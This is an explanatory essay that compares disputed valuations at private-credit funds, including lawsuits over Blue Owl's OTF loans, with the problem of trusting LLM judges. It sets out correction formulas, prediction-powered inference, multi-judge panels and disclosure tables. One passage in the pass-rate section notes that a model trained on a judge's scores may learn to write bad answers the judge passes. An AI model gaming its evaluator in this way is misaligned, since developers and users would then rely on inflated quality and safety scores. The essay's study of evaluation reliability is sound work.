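Investors have sued several advisers for allegedly keeping values too high. Two of the suits concern Blue Owl Technology Finance Corp. (OTF), a business development company (a fund that lends to mid-sized businesses) that lends mostly to software companies. In June, two shareholders sued OTF's adviser (Romero, 2026, *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*). They say the adviser inflated the values that determined its fees, which rose from $95 million in 2021 to $276 million in 2025. They also say OTF's five independent directors sit on the boards of five other Blue Owl funds and each earned over $1 million from the group in 2025.

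The fees rose 191 percent while assets grew 134 percent, but this comparison is weak evidence about the values, because inflated values would have raised both numbers. The adviser also earns fees on income, according to the suit, and higher interest rates would have raised the income from OTF's floating-rate loans even if every valuation was accurate.

The second suit, a class action filed in October, is more specific about the loans. It concerns the documents for OTF's March 2025 merger with a sister fund and does not allege fraud. *Lawsuit accuses Blue Owl of inflating assets in $4.3B merger* (Romero, 2026) reports that 94.4 percent of OTF's assets were Level 3 at the end of 2023. According to the complaint, OTF valued a loan to the software company Acquia at face value at the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023, and in September 2024. Over that period, a benchmark interest rate rose from 0.08 to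 5.33 percent.

On a floating-rate loan, the lender's income rises with interest rates, so higher rates don't necessarily make the loan less valuable. But the borrower has to be able to pay the extra interest. If Acquia's rate had been 6 points above the benchmark, its yearly interest on $100 million would have risen from about $6.1 million to $11.3 million. An unchanged value could still be right if the company was doing well, but an auditor should ask about a value like this, because an adviser that had stopped updating it would have reported the same number.

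The complaint also covers a loan to Pluralsight, an online training company. OTF valued the loan at about $154.3 million, or 96.8 percent of face value, in December 2023. The value fell to $133.2 million in March 2024 and $75 million in June, and Pluralsight restructured its debt in August. A fall of more than half in six months suggests that the first value was too high, but doesn't prove it. Whether it was too high depends on how much of the trouble a buyer could have seen in December. AS 2501 applies the same test to later events.

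Other large managers face similar questions. In July, *St. Louis pension fund sues FS/KKR advisor over alleged excessive fees* (Romero, 2026) reported a pension fund's claim that the adviser had kept values high while collecting $1.696 billion in fees. According to *BlackRock's CEO Exit Signals Private Credit Shift* (Noto, 2026), the head of BlackRock's private credit business left that summer during a federal investigation of valuations.

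#### How the industry replies

FS/KKR's adviser had not responded to the pension fund's suit when Romero reported it, and no court has ruled that the values in the Blue Owl cases were inflated. The industry's general defense is that funds already have strong checks. *How Regulated Funds Value Private Credit*, from the fund industry's trade association, ICI, lists board oversight, independent annual audits and SEC examinations. It also says that funds watch interest rates, credit spreads and each borrower's results between formal valuations for signs that a value needs to change.

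Houlihan Lokey's *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) argues that when an outcome surprises the market, people should examine the whole process instead of blaming one participant. Houlihan Lokey is a valuation firm, so it has an interest in how people judge that process. Its argument is reasonable, since even a careful valuation can turn out badly. But AIG had an auditor, a risk department and a published model, so having several checks doesn't show that they worked.

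Share prices offer some outside evidence. OTF's shares have traded as low as $9.57, about 44 percent below the net asset value of $17.06 per share reported at the time of the merger. Investors may have thought the loans were overvalued by less than that, because these funds borrow to invest. If a fund has borrowed a dollar for every dollar of its shareholders' money, a 22 percent fall in its assets reduces the shareholders' part by 44 percent.

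The low share price also came after the merger, by which time some loans may have lost value. The whole sector was falling too, with an index of business development companies losing 21.4 percent in the year to early August 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Sharp discounts for private credit funds*). Investors may have doubted OTF's valuations, but they may also have expected software companies to do worse, or disliked the fees.

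## How model-given scores can be tied to outside evidence

When a bank buys a tranche that it will later value with its own model, accounting rules require the model's first-day value to match the purchase price. A developer can similarly calibrate a judge model against human grades for some of the same answers. The bank usually has only one price, but the developer can buy as many human grades as it can afford.

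### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of a model's answers. To estimate how many deserve to pass, the developer needs to know two things about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

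true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge model passes 700 of 1,000 answers, and human grades put its sensitivity at 0.95 and its specificity at 0.60, the true rate of good answers is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 55 percent. That means about 545 answers are good, and the judge passes 518 of them. It also passes 182 of the 455 bad ones.

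This judge overstates the score of any model whose true rate is below 89 percent. It also understates differences between models, because a real improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate by only 5.5 points.

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If the developer trains the model on the judge's scores, the model may learn to write bad answers that the judge passes. If that lowered the judge's specificity to 0.50, a pass rate of 70 percent would mean a true rate of about 44 percent, but a developer using the old calibration would still report 55 percent.

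A calibration can also mislead when it comes from a different model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' scores suggested otherwise:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
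| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with a separate calibration for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared calibration made the error much worse. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 1.38 for Qwen's. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so a small error in the calibration becomes a large one in the result. Separate calibrations avoided the confidently wrong result, but with Mistral Large the 95 percent interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

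Similar error rates don't fully solve the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges graded them, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

The grades used for calibration also have to come from an outside source. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts had scored only 15 of its 54 code samples, and that a model calibrated on those 15 labeled the other 39. For most of the test set, the paper therefore measured how well a judge agreed with another model rather than with human experts.

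### Combining many scores with a few human grades

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for scientific data in general that can also correct a judge's scores. The developer has people grade a random sample of the answers, measures the judge's average error on that sample, and subtracts it from the judge's score for the rest. The method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's two error rates.

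Suppose a judge model passes 70 percent of 10,000 answers. People then grade 200 of them, chosen at random. If the judge passed 142 of the 200 and people pass only 112, the judge's pass rate on the sample is 15 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 55 percent. This method works however biased the judge is, as long as the sample is random.

A judge's scores can be noisy as well as biased, and the noise can make an estimate that combines them with human grades less precise than one based on the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the judge's scores according to how well they predict the human grades. If the scores barely predict the human grades, their weight is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human grades.

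The choice of method matters a good deal. For the judge in the example, with 200 human grades and an unlimited number of judge scores, the margins of error at 95 percent confidence are roughly:

| Method | Margin of error, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Correction formula | ±9.0 |
| Human grades alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.5 |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make corrected scores more precise than human grades alone. Their result implies that a judge equally good at passing good answers and failing bad ones must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval,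 an easier benchmark.

One advantage of the formula is that the human grades can come from a set with a different share of good answers than the set being scored, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference would be biased in that case, because it assumes that the judge is off by the same average amount on both sets.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested prediction-powered inference on machine translations that people had already graded, so the true difference between any two systems was known. They hid most of the human grades and tried to recover the difference. Intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95. Including up to 200 human grades raised that rate to nearly 95 percent, with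 narrower intervals than the human grades alone gave. But with very few human grades, the standard significance test could give false positives.

The method also did poorly on Fiedler's biology questions. It correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

### How much human grading a judge can save

With enough judge scores, using a judge reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between its scores and the human ones. In the example this fraction is 0.36, so 200 human grades with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 311 without it.

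In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can do better for pass-or-fail scores on randomly chosen answers. They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, the squared correlation is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human grades needed, however many answers it scores.

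For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge grades 90 of the answers correctly but fails five good answers and passes five bad ones. Only five of the ten answers it fails are bad, so an answer that fails is as likely to be good as bad. The squared correlation is only 0.20, so the judge saves a fifth of the work even though it agrees with people 90 percent of the time. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with people 90 percent of the time, but it would save no work.

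In experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge usually reduced the number of human grades needed by less than half. The main exception was when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The maximum reduction is larger if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. A judge that makes half as many could reduce the human grades needed to a quarter.

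This limit is most serious for a developer's newest model, which may be better than any available judge. It is less serious for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Even judges that are much worse than people can save some human work, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which gives a formula for how many human reviews are still needed. But a small pilot can make the judge look better than it is, and the developer will then collect too few human reviews.

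Human grades are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on European executives' decisions, notes that another group of experts would give different numbers. Adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. A developer that wants to track progress over several years may have to pay a new panel to regrade the old models as well.

### Using a second judge

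An auditor can make its own estimate of an asset's value, and a developer can similarly have another company's model score the same outputs. Doing so removes a judge's preference for its own writing, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, for which many people had labeled each item. When they counted verdicts only as right or wrong, the panel was worth about two independent votes. When they measured how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. They estimated that adding more similar judges, however many, would not raise this figure above 4.0.

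In panels of five or seven judges, the researchers replaced up to two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and their errors were noticeably more varied. But a developer needs human labels to find such judges.

Asking the same judge again adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a small Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 percent of a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and that taking the majority of five votes from the same model raised this to 48.2 percent. Juries of models from different families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

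A developer can save money by sending only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with the decision models whose errors other judges often repeated. Even when they chose the best cutoff in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

A second judge is more independent if it has different evidence from the first. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checking steps instead of only reading the answer. If a judge runs software and it crashes, the crash is evidence the judge could not have got by rereading the code. But if the judge also writes the test, it may misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that wrote the software. An existing test, or one written by the customer, is a better check.

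Collecting more human labels may also be more useful than adding more judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five human-labeled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. The correction cut the largest error to 1.2 percent, about half that of the best combination of 14 models.

### Comparing scores with later results

A fund can compare the values it gave its loans with what the loans later brought in, and a developer can compare a judge model's scores with later results. For example, it could check how often programmers later had to undo code changes that the judge had rated highly. It should use the scores recorded at the time, since a judge that has been given the outcome may score differently. Like the loans that ended early, the changes with known results are not a random sample, because nobody finds out how a rejected change would have worked.

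Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools, and the company uses AI judges to flag problems such as risks to student safety. When staff checked flags from real use, only 0.6 percent were correct at first, according to Russell (2026) in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*. The company then required several runs of a judge to agree before flagging a message, chose the best model for each judge, and softened the rubrics. The share of correct flags rose to 49 percent, and the number of false flags fell by 99 percent.

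Checking flagged messages can't reveal failures the judges missed. MagicSchool also tested its 21 judges on a set of invented serious failures, and the judges caught every one, but that set contains only failures somebody thought of. To find others, staff would have to read messages that no judge had flagged. If one message in 10,000 had a serious problem, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

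Results from use also arrive late. If it takes a year to learn whether software is easy to maintain, the AI developer will probably have replaced both the model and the judge by then. Comparing the old judge's scores with those results can still show what kinds of mistakes it made, and the developer can test whether the new judge makes them too.

### Reporting a cautious score

EU banks hold capital against the gap between an asset's fair value and a lower price they are 90 percent confident of getting. A developer could similarly report a cautious score, the pass rate it is 90 percent confident its model exceeds. In the example, 200 human grades and prediction-powered inference give an estimate of 55 percent and a cautious score of about 51 percent. With 800 human grades, the cautious score would be about 53 percent. A developer that had to justify a release with the cautious score would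 have a reason to collect more evidence.

The cautious score accounts for sampling error but not for an outdated calibration. If the developer thinks training may have reduced the judge's specificity from 0.60 to as low as 0.50, the true rate could be from 44 to 55 percent even without sampling error, and the cautious figure is 44. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) incorporates what is known about a judge's error rates into the estimate and allows these rates to differ between kinds of output.

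A developer can also use several judge models and take the lowest score. If three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 4, it counts as a 4, so a model trained on this score has to do well with all three. But if all three overrate the same kind of answer, the lowest score will be too high as well. Taking the lowest score also means that one bad judge can give good work a low score.

What counts as cautious depends on the decision. MagicSchool raised an alarm only when its judges agreed, which made sense because false alarms were wasting its staff's time. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might instead investigate whenever a single judge flags a problem.

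### What a developer should disclose

Readers of a bank's accounts can see the unobservable inputs behind its Level 3 values and how much the values would change with different inputs. A developer could publish the same kind of information about a judge. For the example, it might look like this, with an invented result for the second judge:

| Item | Disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Judge | Model and version, full prompt, rubric and settings |
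| Raw pass rate | 70% |
| Human grades | 200, from a random sample of this model's answers |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.95 and 0.60 |
| Corrected pass rate | 55% |
| If specificity were 0.10 lower | 44% |
| If sensitivity were 0.10 lower | 67% |
| Corrected pass rate with another company's judge | 51% |

A lower sensitivity raises the corrected rate because it means the judge has failed more good answers. A reader who suspects the judge has become too lenient can use the table to see how much that would matter.

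Scores can change considerably depending on which model is the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang tested ten judges, and a different one was the most accurate on each of three sets of comparisons. Newer or larger judges weren't always better. The largest Qwen3 judge, with 32 billion parameters, was slightly less accurate on one set than the smallest, with 1.7 billion. Even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

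Software around the judge can affect the score too. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated which answer was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't kept the judges' full replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. They recommend saving these replies and reporting how many verdicts the program failed to read.

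Fiedler asks developers to state whether a score is raw or corrected, and whether the calibration comes from the same model's answers. Fiedler also asks them to report the judge's error rates with margins of error. If these look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favorable result. AIG would have found it harder to defend its negative basis adjustment under a rule like that.

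Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using at least two different models. For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most answers are good.

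The comparison with experts is the strongest of these checks because it is the only one that uses outside evidence. Google suggests that disagreement between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful early warning, but agreement doesn't show that the judges are still accurate.

If the developer publishes the detailed scores, readers can sometimes find problems without any human grades. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) checked whether judges' overall verdicts followed from their scores on each criterion in a rubric, and found that many widely used judges did not apply their rubrics faithfully. If a judge rates one answer higher on every criterion but prefers the other overall, something other than the rubric has affected the verdict.

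Disclosing a test's scale is less informative. The summary of Anthropic's behavioral audit gives the number of scenarios, sessions and scored dimensions, which shows how broad the audit is. To tell whether its roughly 69,000 scores per model are right, a reader would need to know how often the judge agrees with people on each dimension and whether a different judge would rank the models in the same order.

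### When no person can check the answer

All the corrections so far require someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody can do this for some tasks, such as judging a long argument on a question that experts haven't settled. The developer then can't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and has no human grades to combine with the judge's scores.

One option is to calibrate the judge on easier tasks and assume that its error rates stay the same on harder ones, but this is risky. In the example, if the judge's specificity were 0.60 on the easy tasks but 0.30 on the hard ones, it would pass 70 percent of the bad answers to the hard tasks. The developer would then see a 70 percent pass rate on the hard tasks even if every answer was wrong.

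The judge may not even rank models correctly. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks other models' answers against its own. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while model B gets those 70 and 20 more. On the 30 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so A scores 90 and B scores 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that better models always get lower scores on yes-or-no questions when the models being judged are right wherever the judge is right.

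*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that collecting more comparisons from the same judge can't separate the quality of an answer from the judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation. If a judge prefers a long answer to a short one, the long answer may be better or the judge may be biased toward length. Any assumption about the size of that bias fits the data equally well, as long as the estimates of quality change to match.

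The work describes two ways around this. The developer can get a few trusted labels, which may be impossible for these tasks, or show the judge the same answer in different forms, such as a short and a long version with the same content. If the judge scores the long version higher, the difference must come from a bias toward length, and the developer can correct for it without knowing whether the answer is right. But this second method removes only the biases that the developer tests for, and a judge with no bias toward length can still give a false argument a high score.

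The developer can still test the judge by planting known mistakes in answers, though these may be easier to find than mistakes people would miss. People can also check parts of an answer, such as a calculation or a quotation. An error in one part can show that the answer is wrong, but correct parts don't prove that the conclusion follows from them.

Evidence can also come from sources other than human judgment. A program can check a formal proof that no mathematician could follow, if people can confirm that it proves the intended statement. An experiment can test a scientific prediction, and a developer can score a forecast once the date has passed. In these cases the developer is like the holder of a CDO tranche in 2008, who couldn't establish its value at the time but would eventually find out what it paid.

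Other answers may never get such a test. If a model recommends a strategy to a government and the government follows it, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The developer can report how consistent the judge is and how well it scores answers to similar questions that people can check, but the developer doesn't have the evidence to calculate how often the model's advice is right when people can't check it.
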